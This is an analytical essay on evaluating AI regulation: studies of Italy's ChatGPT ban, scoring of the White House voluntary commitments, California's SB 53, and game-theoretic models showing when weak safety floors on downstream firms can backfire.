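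A later study, *Beyond Code* (2025), uses the same before-and-after comparison and estimates that Italian programmers' productivity immediately fell by 8.7% on average. The ban didn't affect everyone equally, as the title of a second paper by Kreitmeir and Raschky, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), indicates. They also stress that the ban covered only one product. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology, still worked in Italy, as did rival chatbots such as Claude and Bard. Losing all of these tools at once might have had a larger effect.

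Italians could also get round the ban with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country. *Beyond Code* reports that Italian searches for "VPN" rose markedly during the ban and returned to their earlier level when it ended. The searches came from all internet users, and some of those people may not have gone on to use a VPN, so the increase doesn't show how many programmers evaded the ban.

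This matters for the 8.7%, because programmers who kept their access dilute the average:

measured fall = fall among programmers who lost access × share of programmers who lost access

The 8.7% fall in output is a reasonable estimate of the ban's average effect on Italian programmers in its first days, but a poor estimate of what losing ChatGPT does to a programmer who relies on it. The average includes people who never used ChatGPT and people who evaded the ban. For example, if a third of Italian programmers had never used ChatGPT, a third used a VPN, and only the remaining third lost access and became less productive, that third's output would have had to fall by about 26% (8.7% × 3, author's own calculation) to produce the measured average. With less evasion, the same average would imply a smaller loss for each person affected.

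Neither figure measures privacy, the reason for the ban. A study of the benefit would have to estimate how much personal data the ban kept from being collected or exposed, which GitHub records do not show. Evasion would reduce the benefit as well as the disruption, since people in Italy who reached ChatGPT through a VPN could still type personal details into it. Little measured disruption might therefore mean that the rule was easy to live with, or that many people evaded it and it protected them less.

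The study design would also be hard to reuse for frontier safety laws, because the developers those laws cover sell the same models in every country.

### The White House commitments

Most of the evidence on those developers comes from eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. The Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to make them in 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, guard the files that contain a trained model, report on each model's limits and reward outsiders who find flaws. They faced no penalty for breaking these promises.

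Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. They then looked for evidence of each indicator in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments. For example, the companies had committed to "protecting children" without saying what that involved.

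The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. Scores also varied a great deal between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | Half the companies make no such models and mostly scored well by default; the other half averaged 84% |
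| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Securing the files of trained models | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The paper gives two averages for security, 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. The lower one must be right, because 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and the other five each met at most two of the three indicators. That makes at most 10 indicators met out of a possible 48, or 21%.

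A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, which is similar to the silence of New York's employers. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its most valuable files. A low security score might therefore reflect either poor security or sensible discretion. But Wang and colleagues knew which 16 companies had made the promises, because the White House had published the list. No one has a comparable count for Local Law 144.

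High scores are also less informative than they look. Every company scored a point for reporting what its models can do, which a company with a product to sell would do anyway. The scoring rewarded any constructive step without subtracting points for conduct that worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

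The study's main limitation is that it has no data from before the commitments and no comparison group. It shows what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, but some of them may have been doing the same things before they promised anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Joining the forum may have improved members' conduct, or companies that already took safety seriously may have been more likely to join. The companies that signed the commitments first also scored higher than those that signed two months later (69% versus 45%). Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' businesses already fitted the commitments better.

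They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such promises, partly to clarify whether anything has changed. This would help, although companies have an obvious interest in presenting existing practices as new. A short report on the day a company signs would give evaluators a baseline that is harder to embellish later.

### The first year of SB 53 and the Code of Practice

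SB 53 turns some of these promises into law. In February 2026, about a month after it took effect, its sponsor, Scott Wiener, said it was too early to judge whether it worked, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* noted that California's Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official system for reporting incidents and was giving developers contact details to use in the meantime.

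The law does avoid the worst problem with Local Law 144, because outsiders can estimate a developer's revenue and computing power much better than the weight that a hiring manager gives to a score. The California law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties apply to those that also earn more than $500 million a year. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out both thresholds. A journalist could find out in an afternoon whether a large developer has a safety framework on its website, and a developer without one is probably breaking the law.

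But outsiders can see only part of what the law requires developers to write:

| Document | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Reviewed at least once a year | Everyone |
| Transparency report on a model | Before release | Everyone |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from the developer's own use of its models | Normally every three months | The state, in confidence |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | The state; the public gets anonymised summaries from 2027 |

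Researchers could score the developers' public documents much as Wang and colleagues scored the White House promises. The scores would show which developers publish more detailed plans, but not whether staff follow them. Only officials can read the confidential summaries, which might reveal more about what staff do.

A lack of incident reports is also hard to interpret. A developer that files none may have had no incidents, may have missed them, or may have decided that what happened fell outside the definition. The 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so a developer that never searches its records would never miss it. Mondaq lists "discover" among the important terms that the law leaves undefined. Even if SB 53 had covered the Medicare breach, the 15 days would not have started until OpenAI found the breach weeks later.

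Enforcement has produced little evidence so far. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company big enough to face the penalty (author's calculation). The lack of any confirmed penalty by early December 2026 could equally reflect good compliance or a regulator that had not looked closely.

Developers can sign and follow the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Most leading developers signed it in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not a natural comparison group for measuring the effect of the rules, because it has the same legal duties as the other developers and merely has to show compliance in another way. It also chose not to sign, so any difference in its conduct may have existed before the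 Code did.

The dates of enforcement may be more useful, because the power to fine providers began a year after the duties did. An evaluator could compare what the same companies published and tested in the year without fines with what they do afterward. If conduct improves sharply after August 2026, the threat of a fine is one likely reason. But the overlap with SB 53 would confuse this comparison too, as would the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents just before enforcement began.

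### What it would take to measure harm

Writing in 2025, Wang and colleagues said that there was little evidence on the strengths and weaknesses of either voluntary or mandatory approaches to AI. The studies so far have measured what was easy to observe from outside:

| Rule | What researchers measured | Comparison group | Harm at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Posted audits and notices | None | Discrimination in hiring |
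| Italy's ban | Programmers' output; searches for VPNs | Programmers in other countries | Misuse of personal data |
| White House commitments | Published evidence on 30 indicators | None | Accidents, misuse and loss of public trust |

The only study with a comparison group measured a drawback of the rule and a way of evading it. Evidence like this gives lawmakers a biased picture. Lost output shows up in data within days, but the benefits of a privacy or safety rule may not show up in any data, so an honest summary of the evidence can make a worthwhile rule seem to have only drawbacks.

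Some harms can be measured, though. Discrimination in hiring is far more common than catastrophic accidents, and researchers have a standard way to detect it. They send employers pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or sex and count how many of each get a reply. To evaluate Local Law 144, they could have done this in New York and in another city, before and after July 2023, and checked whether the gap in replies narrowed more in New York.

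The number of applications a study needs depends on the size of the effect. Suppose 10% of applications from one group get a reply and 7% from another, and the law closes this gap completely in New York. By the usual statistical standards, a study would need about 45,000 applications across the two groups, two cities and two periods (author's own calculation). If only half of employers use covered software, the law could close only about half of the gap, and the study would need about 175,000. That would be a very large study, but it would take a couple of years, compared with more than a decade to study the rare AI accidents in the earlier example.

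Researchers can no longer send applications to collect a baseline from before July 2023. They could still use the method to test the effect of the city's stricter enforcement if they collect a new baseline before employers respond to it.

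## How an incentive model predicts the effect of a rule

Laufer and colleagues used a model to predict that a weak safety rule can make AI less safe. They released the model in March 2025 and published a revised version in the journal *PNAS* in July 2026. The model's simplest version requires only school algebra.

### Two firms and a safety floor

In the incentive model, an *upstream developer* builds a general-purpose AI model, and a *downstream firm* adapts it for a particular use and sells the result. For example, a large technology company might build a language model, and a healthcare software company might turn it into a tool that summarises doctors' notes. Both firms can spend money to make the tool safer. Laufer and colleagues count any spending that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as spending on filters, research into unsafe uses, and extra training that stops the AI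 model from giving harmful answers.

The simplest version measures safety on a single scale that starts at zero. Events happen in this order:

1. The government announces a *safety floor*, a legal minimum level of safety. It can set one for the developer, one for the downstream firm, or one for each.
2. The developer raises safety from zero to *b*₀, or walks away.
3. The downstream firm sees *b*₀ and raises safety further to *b*₁, or walks away.
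4. The product goes on sale and the firms split the revenue. If either has walked away, both earn nothing.

Their profits are:

developer's profit = *s* × *r* × *b*₁ − *c*₀ × *b*₀²

downstream firm's profit = (1 − *s*) × *r* × *b*₁ − *c*₁ × (*b*₁ − *b*₀)²

Here *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, *s* is the developer's share of that revenue, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ set how expensive safety work is for each firm. Revenue depends only on the safety of the finished product, because customers don't care which firm did the work. The squares mean that doubling the effort quadruples the cost, which reflects the idea that early improvements are easier than later ones. They also mean that two firms that split the work evenly spend less in total than one firm doing all of it.

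The model assumes that penalties are strict enough to stop anyone from selling a product below the floor, so it leaves out the weak enforcement that New York's auditors found.

### Working backwards from the last move

The developer moves first, but its best choice depends on what the downstream firm will do later. An analyst therefore starts with the last move, working out what the downstream firm would do in every situation it could face, and then finds the developer's best choice given those responses. Game theorists call this *backward induction*.

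In one case, *c*₀, *c*₁ and *r* all equal 1, the firms split revenue equally, and there is no rule. The downstream firm receives a model with safety level *b*₀ and raises it by *x*. Each extra unit of safety brings the firm 0.5, its half of the revenue. Its total cost is *x*², so a small further increase costs 2*x* per unit. It keeps adding safety while 2*x* is less than 0.5 and stops at *x* = 0.25, whatever level the developer delivered.

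The developer can therefore expect the final level to be *b*₀ + 0.25. It also earns 0.5 per unit of its own effort, at a marginal cost of 2*b*₀, so it stops at 0.25 too. The finished product reaches a level of 0.50 and earns revenue of 0.50. Each firm receives 0.25, spends 0.25² = 0.0625, and keeps 0.1875.

Suppose the government forbids the downstream firm to sell a product with a safety level below 0.49, slightly less than the 0.50 the product already reaches. The analysis again starts from the last move, which is the downstream firm's. If the developer delivers 0.25, the downstream firm still goes on to 0.50. If the developer does no safety work, the downstream firm would prefer to stop at 0.25, but it must now reach 0.49 or give up the product. Reaching 0.49 costs 0.49² = 0.2401 and brings in 0.245, which leaves a profit of 0.0049. Giving up the product would earn nothing, so the firm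 complies.

Under the rule, the developer can deliver a safety level of 0.25 and earn 0.1875, or deliver zero and earn 0.245 at no cost. It therefore delivers zero, and the finished product has a safety level of 0.49, slightly lower than it would have been with no rule (author's own calculation).

Laufer and colleagues call the developer's behavior *free-riding*, which means cutting one's own effort because another party will make up for it. The developer gives up 0.005 in revenue and saves 0.0625 in costs. Without the rule, this would not have been profitable, because the downstream firm would have stopped at 0.25 and the developer would have earned only 0.125. The developer takes advantage of the floor, which guarantees that the downstream firm will make up the shortfall.

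### Which floors backfire

A rule *backfires* if it leaves the final product less safe than it would be with no rule. In this example, floors between 0.375 and 0.50 backfire. A developer that does no safety work earns half the floor, and it prefers this to its usual 0.1875 when the floor is above 0.375. A floor of 0.50 or more can't backfire, because the product must reach at least that level to go on sale.

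The table shows what happens as the government raises a floor that applies only to the downstream firm (author's own calculations, using the formulas in Laufer and colleagues).

| Downstream floor | Developer delivers | Final safety | Developer earns | Downstream firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
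| 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.023 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |

The damage is greatest at the bottom of the range. A floor of 0.30 has no effect, a floor of 0.38 cuts safety by almost a quarter, and a floor of 0.49 cuts it by only 2%. A legislator who lowered a bill's floor from 0.49 to 0.38 as a compromise with industry would make the product considerably less safe.

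All the floors that backfire are *weak floors*, meaning they are at or below the level the firms would reach without any rule. A sensible government might still set one, because governments often write existing good practice into law so that firms can comply without much trouble. If a government surveyed downstream products, found them at about 0.50, and set the legal minimum slightly lower to be safe, its floor would fall in the range that backfires.

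Stricter floors make the product safer, but at a large cost to the downstream firm. Above a floor of 0.50, the downstream firm can't afford to do all the work itself, so the developer does just enough to keep it from dropping out. Laufer and colleagues say the rule lets the developer "squeeze" the downstream firm. A floor of 1.00 more than doubles the developer's profit and leaves the downstream firm with none. Above 2.00, the two firms together can't cover their costs, so the product is no longer made (author's own calculation).

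### Why some weak floor always backfires

The numbers so far come from one convenient case, but Laufer and colleagues prove a more general theorem. In any version of this game where each firm gets a share of the revenue, at least one weak floor on the downstream firm backfires. This holds however expensive safety is for either firm and however much customers pay for it, provided they pay something.

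The proof first compares the developer's options with and without a weak floor. The developer's best unregulated choice is still available under the floor. Any outcome in which the downstream firm goes beyond the floor was also possible without the rule, and the developer rejected it in favor of that choice. The only new outcomes are those in which the downstream firm stops exactly at the floor, so the floor can change the developer's behavior only if the developer prefers one of these to its best unregulated choice.

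Suppose the floor is slightly below the level that the product would have reached without regulation. If the developer cuts back on safety work and lets the downstream firm stop at the floor, it loses only its share of the revenue from that small difference. As the floor moves closer to the unregulated level, this loss shrinks toward zero, while the saving from doing less safety work stays substantial. When the floor is close enough, the saving exceeds the loss and the developer cuts back.

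The way the firms share revenue affects how far below the unregulated level a floor can be and still backfire. When the developer can safely drop to zero, the range of such floors is *s* × *r* ÷ (4 × *c*₀) wide, or 0.125 in the worked example. If the developer's share were 10%, the range would run only from 0.475 to 0.50. If it were 80%, the range would start at about 0.30 (author's own calculations). A developer with a large share initially does more of the safety work, so it has more to cut.

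The proof also implies that a rule backfires only when the downstream firm does just the legal minimum. An outsider could check whether downstream products are well above that minimum. If they are, this kind of free-riding could not explain a fall in their safety.

One objection is that a downstream firm that had to do all the safety work would renegotiate for more of the revenue. In the March 2025 version, Laufer and colleagues therefore let the two firms bargain over the split after the government announces the rule and before either firm starts work. In their own example, which also uses a floor of 0.49, the firms choose the split that gives them the highest combined profit.

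The developer ends up with a larger share, 87.75%, because dividing the work lowers the total cost of the work. With so little of the revenue, the downstream firm can't afford to do everything, so the developer has to do its part. Each contributes 0.245, at a combined cost of 0.12, compared with 0.24 when the downstream firm works alone. The developer earns 0.36995, and the downstream firm breaks even.

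Bargaining removes nearly all of the free-riding in this example, since the developer's contribution falls only from 0.25 to 0.245. But the product still stops at 0.49, because a downstream firm with an eighth of the revenue has no reason to go beyond the legal minimum.

A real firm also seems unlikely to agree to a bargain that left it with nothing. But in the same version, Laufer and colleagues tried two fairer bargaining methods, one that maximises the product of the two profits and one that maximises the smaller profit, and found floors that backfired under all three methods. In the *PNAS* version, they treat the split as fixed in the main game and bargaining as a variation.

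### Floors for both firms

The result is different if the rule applies to the developer. Suppose the government requires the developer to reach 0.50 and sets no separate floor for the downstream firm. The developer can't leave this work to anyone else, and the downstream firm still adds its usual 0.25, so the product reaches 0.75. The developer's profit falls to 0.125 and the downstream firm's rises to 0.3125 (author's calculation). A floor of 0.25 or lower would change nothing, because the developer does that much anyway. According to Laufer and colleagues, a floor on the developer alone never backfires in their model.

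Most of the duties in the American state laws on frontier models fall on developers, so the warning about backfiring doesn't apply directly to those duties. It is more relevant to rules on businesses that use AI. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would limit what states can require of developers but not of deployers. This would create the risky arrangement in the model only if states then set minimum safety levels for deployers, which a duty to publish a document does not do.

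The most favorable results come from regulating both firms. Laufer and colleagues consider a rule that requires the developer to reach a safety level of 0.50 and the finished product to reach 1.00. Each firm then adds 0.50, at a cost of 0.25, and receives half of the revenue of 1.00. Safety doubles from its unregulated level, and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25.

A rule that only takes choices away from firms can still make them richer, because each firm pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue that work brings in. Without the rule, both firms therefore do less safety work than would be best for the two of them together. A single company that owned both firms would receive all of the revenue and would choose 0.50 for each, which is what the two floors require (author's own calculation).

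The firms could try to reach the same result by agreement. Suppose both promise to contribute 0.50, and the developer keeps its promise. The downstream firm then earns 0.25 if it keeps its own promise, or 0.3125 if it adds only its usual 0.25, so it breaks the promise. This leaves the developer with a profit of 0.125, less than it would have earned with no agreement. The developer can foresee this, so it never makes the extra effort (author's own calculation). Laufer and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two people both do worse because neither can trust the other to cooperate.

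A floor on both firms solves the problem because the downstream firm can no longer go back on its word. In the language of game theory, the rule acts as a *commitment device*. Laufer and colleagues prove that this, too, works in general. Start from the unregulated levels and raise the developer's floor by a small amount *e*, and the floor on the finished product by twice as much. Each firm then has to do *e* more work. The developer's profit changes by:

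*s* × *r* × *e* − *c*₀ × *e*²

The first term is the developer's share of the revenue from the other firm's extra work, which costs the developer nothing. The developer's own extra work roughly pays for itself at first, because the developer had already been working up to the point where doing slightly more would just break even. The second term is the developer's loss as its own extra work gets harder. When *e* is small, the first term is larger, so the developer gains, as does the downstream firm by the same reasoning. In the worked example *e* is 0.25, and each firm gains 0.5 × 0.25 − 0.25² = 0.0625, the difference between 0.25 and 0.1875. The gain reaches zero when *e* is 0.50, so floors above 0.75 and 1.50 would cost the firms money (author's own calculation).

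A floor for each firm is not enough if the developer's floor is very low, because the downstream rule would remain nearly as prone to backfire as before. Suppose the downstream floor is 0.49 and the government adds a developer floor of 0.10. The developer then does only the required 0.10, and the product still ends up at 0.49. To prevent this, the developer's floor would have to be about 0.24, almost as much as the developer would do with no rule (author's own calculation).

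Laufer and colleagues suggest that the commitment effect may help explain why some companies call for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita's explanation is similar, but his firms are rivals, while the firms in Laufer and colleagues' model are a supplier and its customer. In their model, however, the developer also has a reason to prefer a different law. The developer earns 0.25 when both firms have floors and 0.414 when only the downstream firm has to reach 1.00, with the same safety in both cases. A developer that publicly supports "regulation" might therefore be hoping for strict rules on its customers, and one would have to look at which bills it supports to tell.

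### Adding performance and several uses

Customers also pay for *performance*, meaning how well a product does its job, so firms have to divide their efforts between performance and safety. In the full model, each firm therefore chooses a level of both, and work on one can affect the cost of the other. For example, cleaning up training data might improve both, while a strict filter might block useful answers and make good performance more expensive.

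A weak floor can still backfire after this change. In the June 2025 version, Laufer and colleagues prove that every game with squared costs has some weak downstream floor that backfires, provided both firms would invest in both safety and performance without a rule. This holds whether the two kinds of work help each other, are unrelated, or interfere with each other up to a certain limit. The theorem as printed sets the floor just below the developer's unregulated level, but the proof requires a floor just below the finished product's level. In the simple example above, a floor just below the developer's 0.25 would have no effect.

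The result on floors for both firms also requires that safety and performance not affect each other's costs too strongly in either direction. If working on one makes the other much cheaper, the market may already push firms to invest heavily in both, and forcing them to do more safety work might not raise their profits. A rule could still be worth having for safety, but the firms would have less reason to welcome it.

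Laufer and colleagues also solved one example by computer for 105,651 combinations of floors. Some combinations made the product less safe than having no rule, and others raised both firms' profits. In a second set of 49,686 games, which covered different splits of the revenue, few combinations backfired, and the loss of safety was modest. Combinations that benefited both firms were more common. The proof that backfiring is widespread shows only that nearly every game of this kind has some floor that backfires. A government might be unlikely to choose that floor, and the damage might be small.

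Most general-purpose models have many uses, and Laufer and colleagues also give an example with one developer and three downstream firms. In the March 2025 version, a safety floor of 1.2 on all three downstream firms made two products less safe and one safer, and lowered their combined safety. To see how this can happen, suppose the products would reach invented safety levels of 1.5, 1.3 and 0.9 without a rule. If the developer cuts back and each downstream firm does only what the law requires, all three products end up at 1.2, and the total drops from 3.7 to 3.6.

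Adding up the safety levels doesn't show whether the public is worse off, because the model doesn't include how many people each product can hurt. If most accidents came from the product at 0.9, raising its level to 1.2 might prevent more harm than the other two changes cause. If the product that fell from 1.5 were a medical tool, the opposite could be true.

The example changed in the *PNAS* version, where the floor makes all three products less safe. Both versions also include a floor for the developer alone, which makes every product slightly safer, and floors for both levels, which avoid backfiring and make the least safe product safer. These pictures only illustrate a mechanism, since slightly different numbers change which products become safer and which become less safe.

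### What the model can and can't tell a lawmaker

Laufer and colleagues describe their findings as "existence results", which show that an outcome can occur under certain incentives. They have not measured the effects of any existing law, and they did not take the costs and revenues in their examples from real companies, so a lawmaker can't compare the figure of 0.375 directly with a bill. Applying the result to a real market would require estimates of how safe products would be without the rule, what safety work costs each firm, and how the firms share revenue.

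Defenders of this kind of work point to older models that were just as simple, such as Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can make everybody's journey slower because too many drivers switch to it. Planners might have overlooked this possibility without the model, and researchers could then look for real cases. The model of backfiring regulation could be useful in the same way. For now, it is a reason to ask how developers will respond to a rule on their customers, but only weak evidence that they will respond as the model predicts. Tsoy reaches an opposing result using different assumptions.

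The model also compares only one kind of rule, a minimum level of safety, applied to different targets and set at different levels. Laufer and colleagues say it should not guide a choice between taxes and product liability, for example. It also does not help decide whether to require audits, because everyone in the model can already see exactly how safe the product is. Many of the AI laws now in force rely on disclosure and reporting, so the model can predict little about their effects until they also require a certain level of safety.

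The incentive model also leaves out several features of the real market. The main analysis has one developer and one downstream firm. Laufer and colleagues leave open what would happen with competition at either level, or if the downstream firm paid a fixed price instead of a share of its revenue. A developer with rivals might lose customers if it stopped doing safety work, since a downstream firm could buy a model that needed less fixing.

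Finally, a floor can backfire only if customers pay for safety. If they paid nothing for it, firms would do no safety work without a rule, and a floor could not push safety below zero. A hospital will pay more for a tool that makes fewer mistakes with its own patients, so firms already do safety work that a badly designed rule could displace. The hospital has much less reason to pay for protection against a stranger using the same underlying AI model to build a weapon, which is the kind of disaster that frontier laws target. Where firms now do little about a danger because nobody pays them to, even a low floor may be an improvement, and under the incentive model lawmakers have less reason to fear that it will backfire.

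## How the prediction depends on the assumptions

The prediction that weak floors backfire comes from a single model and does not hold under other reasonable assumptions. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a similar supply chain but finds that a weak floor on downstream firms has no effect and that a stricter one never leads anyone to invest less in safety.

### A supply chain where weak floors do nothing

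In Tsoy's model, one upstream developer sells access to its AI model to several competing downstream firms. Tsoy gives the example of travel agencies that each want a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot saves an agency money but might give bad legal advice to someone who wants to cancel a booking. When such an accident happens, the agency suffers a damaged reputation or a penalty, and the developer doesn't.

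Events happen in this order:

1. The developer decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each downstream firm bargains separately with the developer over the fee for using the AI model.
3. Each downstream firm decides how much safety work to add.
4. The downstream firms decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

Safety work here means collecting examples that train the AI model to behave safely. An agency's own examples fit its product better, so the developer's examples count for less. The product's safety level is the agency's work plus the developer's work after this discount. The agency wants to keep down the sum of two costs:

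cost to the agency = *H* ÷ (safety level) + *λ* × (the agency's own safety work)

Here *H* sets how much accidents hurt the agency, and *λ* is the price of a unit of safety work. Tsoy divides *H* by a power of the safety level, and this example uses a power of 1 for simplicity. Suppose *H* is 100 and *λ* is 1. At a safety level of 5, the agency's loss from accidents is 100 ÷ 5 = 20. One more unit of safety would reduce that loss by 3.3, to about 16.7, for a price of 1, so the agency adds it. The agency stops at 10, because the next unit would reduce the loss by only 0.9 (author's own calculation).

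Whatever the developer delivers, the agency adds only enough to bring the product up to 10. If the developer delivers 4, the agency adds 6, and if the developer delivers 1, the agency adds 9. If the developer delivers 12, the agency adds nothing and the product stays at 12.

A legal floor of 8 therefore changes nothing. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the developer cuts back because the floor guarantees that its customer will make up the shortfall, but in Tsoy's model the customer would have made it up anyway. A floor of 14 makes the agencies do more, and the developer does at least as much as before.

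The developer still has a reason to invest, even though its customers would fill the gap. Each piece of work it does saves every agency the cost of doing the same work, so with ten agencies, one piece can replace ten. But the developer recovers only part of that saving when it bargains for higher fees, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry.

### Why the two models disagree

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to simplifications by Laufer and colleagues, who assume quadratic costs and do not directly model downstream competition and bargaining. Each explanation can be checked against the equations.

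Competition is probably not the reason. In Tsoy's equations, a downstream firm's safety work doesn't depend on how much its rivals do. Competition may change the level of safety the firm aims for, say from 10 to 12, but the firm would still make up any shortfall.

Bargaining alone can't be the reason either, because floors still backfired in the March 2025 version by Laufer and colleagues, which included it. But the firms in that version agree on a revenue split before anyone starts work, while those in Tsoy's model settle the fee after the developer has done its safety work, so the fee can reflect what the developer delivered.

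The prediction depends on both the assumed costs and the assumed benefits of safety. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the benefit of an extra unit of safety stays the same while its cost rises, so the downstream firm adds a fixed amount to whatever level of safety it receives. In Tsoy's model, each unit of work costs the same but prevents fewer accidents the safer the product already is, so the firm adds only enough to reach a fixed level of safety. Tsoy shows that the result holds for many relationships between safety work and accidents, but still assumes that each unit of work costs the same.

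Real firms probably fall somewhere between. Let *v* be how quickly the benefit of an extra unit shrinks as the product gets safer, and *w* how quickly the cost of an extra unit grows as the firm does more. If the developer cuts its safety work slightly, the downstream firm makes up this share of the cut (author's own derivation):

share made up = *v* ÷ (*v* + *w*)

Laufer and colleagues set *v* to zero, so the firm makes up nothing, while Tsoy sets *w* to zero, so the firm makes up everything. If *v* and *w* are equal, the firm makes up half. Whenever the firm makes up less than 100% and the developer earns a fixed share of revenue, the reasoning behind the theorem on backfiring still holds, and some weak floor makes the product less safe.

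How the developer is paid matters at least as much. In a version of Laufer and colleagues' worked example that changes only the payment, the downstream firm keeps all the revenue and pays the developer half of what is left after the firm's own safety costs. The firm then adds 0.50 instead of 0.25, because it receives all the revenue from its extra work. The developer still delivers 0.25, so the product reaches 0.75.

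If the government sets a floor of 0.74 and the developer does no safety work, the downstream firm would have to reach 0.74 alone, at a cost of about 0.55. That would leave 0.19 to share, and the developer would earn less than 0.10. The developer earns 0.1875 by doing its usual work, so it has no reason to stop (author's own calculation). The floor no longer backfires, even though the downstream firm still adds a fixed amount.

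More generally, a weak floor can only raise the costs of a downstream firm that receives a poor model. If the developer's fee shrinks as those costs grow, the floor makes cutting back less attractive. If the developer instead takes a share of revenue, its customer bears the whole cost of the extra work.

Researchers could investigate this disagreement by observing whether downstream firms do less safety work when the base model is safer. When a developer releases a safer version, they could record how much its customers spend on filters and testing before and after, and compare them with firms that use other models. If spending doesn't change, the assumption by Laufer and colleagues is closer to the truth. If it falls by about as much as the new version saves, Tsoy's is closer. The comparison would be imperfect because new versions usually change performance and price too. Researchers could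 also use contracts between developers and their customers to check whether a developer earns less when it leaves more work to others.

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) offers a third possible answer. It models a developer and two competing downstream firms, such as two makers of AI legal assistants. The firms pay to *fine-tune* the developer's model (train it further on their own data) and pay again each time a customer uses it. In the paper's analysis, at given prices, a downstream firm fine-tunes more when the base model is better. A better product attracts more customers, so a small improvement for each customer brings in more money in total.

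Qian and colleagues study quality in general and include no safety floor, so their model doesn't predict whether a floor would backfire. But if safety work follows the same pattern as quality, downstream firms would respond to a developer's cut in safety work by cutting their own.

Their model also helps answer how competition affects the work that downstream firms do, a question Laufer and colleagues left open. Firms do less fine-tuning when competition on price is stronger, because each sale earns less, and more when competition on quality is stronger. Tsoy finds a similar tension, in which competition pushes downstream firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit but also reduces the profits that make investment worthwhile. Adding competition to a model can therefore shift its predictions in either direction, depending on what the firms compete on.

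### Where the predictions agree

The table compares the two models that include safety floors. A strong floor here is one set above the safety level that products would reach without a rule.

| Rule | Laufer and colleagues | Tsoy |
|---|---|---|
| Weak downstream floor | No change, or a less safe product if the floor is close to the unregulated level | No change |
| Strong downstream floor | The product reaches the floor, and the downstream firm's profit falls | The product reaches the floor, and the developer does as much safety work as before or more |
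| Upstream floor above the developer's usual level | The product gets safer by the full increase | The product gets safer only if the developer goes beyond the downstream firms' own target |

The models differ on upstream floors as well as on backfiring. Suppose a law makes the developer in the travel example deliver 7 instead of 4. By the logic of Laufer and colleagues, the finished product would be 3 units safer. In Tsoy's model, the agencies cut their own work from 6 to 3, so the product stays at 10 and the chatbot is no safer. The law might still save money, because the developer does once what every agency would otherwise do separately. Tsoy finds that a moderate upstream floor raises the industry's combined profit whenever downstream firms are doing some safety work.

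Both models predict that a weak downstream floor does not make products safer if downstream firms are alike, and that an upstream floor does not make products less safe if the developer stays in the market. These are *robust predictions*, meaning that they still hold when a model's doubtful assumptions change. But they have exceptions in circumstances that the main versions of both models leave out.

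The first prediction can fail if some firms lag behind the others. Tsoy extends the model to downstream firms with different costs, each of which tops up safety to its own target. Suppose three firms have targets of 12, 10 and 6, and the government sets a floor of 9. The first two don't change, and the third goes from 6 to 9 (author's own calculation). The floor has little effect on most of the market but a large effect on its least safe product, which may cause most of the accidents. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, a gain like this can come with losses for the other products, as in their example with three downstream firms.

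Very strict rules can also drive companies out of the market. In the worked example from Laufer and colleagues, a floor above about 0.68 on the developer alone would make its business unprofitable (author's own calculation). Customers might then stop using AI, in which case there would be no AI accidents, or they might switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In Tsoy's model, downstream firms that switch lose the benefit of the developer's extra safety work and reach only their own target. If the developer had been delivering a safety level of 12 and the firms' target was 10, the product's safety would fall to 10. An upstream floor can therefore make products less safe if it is strict enough to push out a careful developer.

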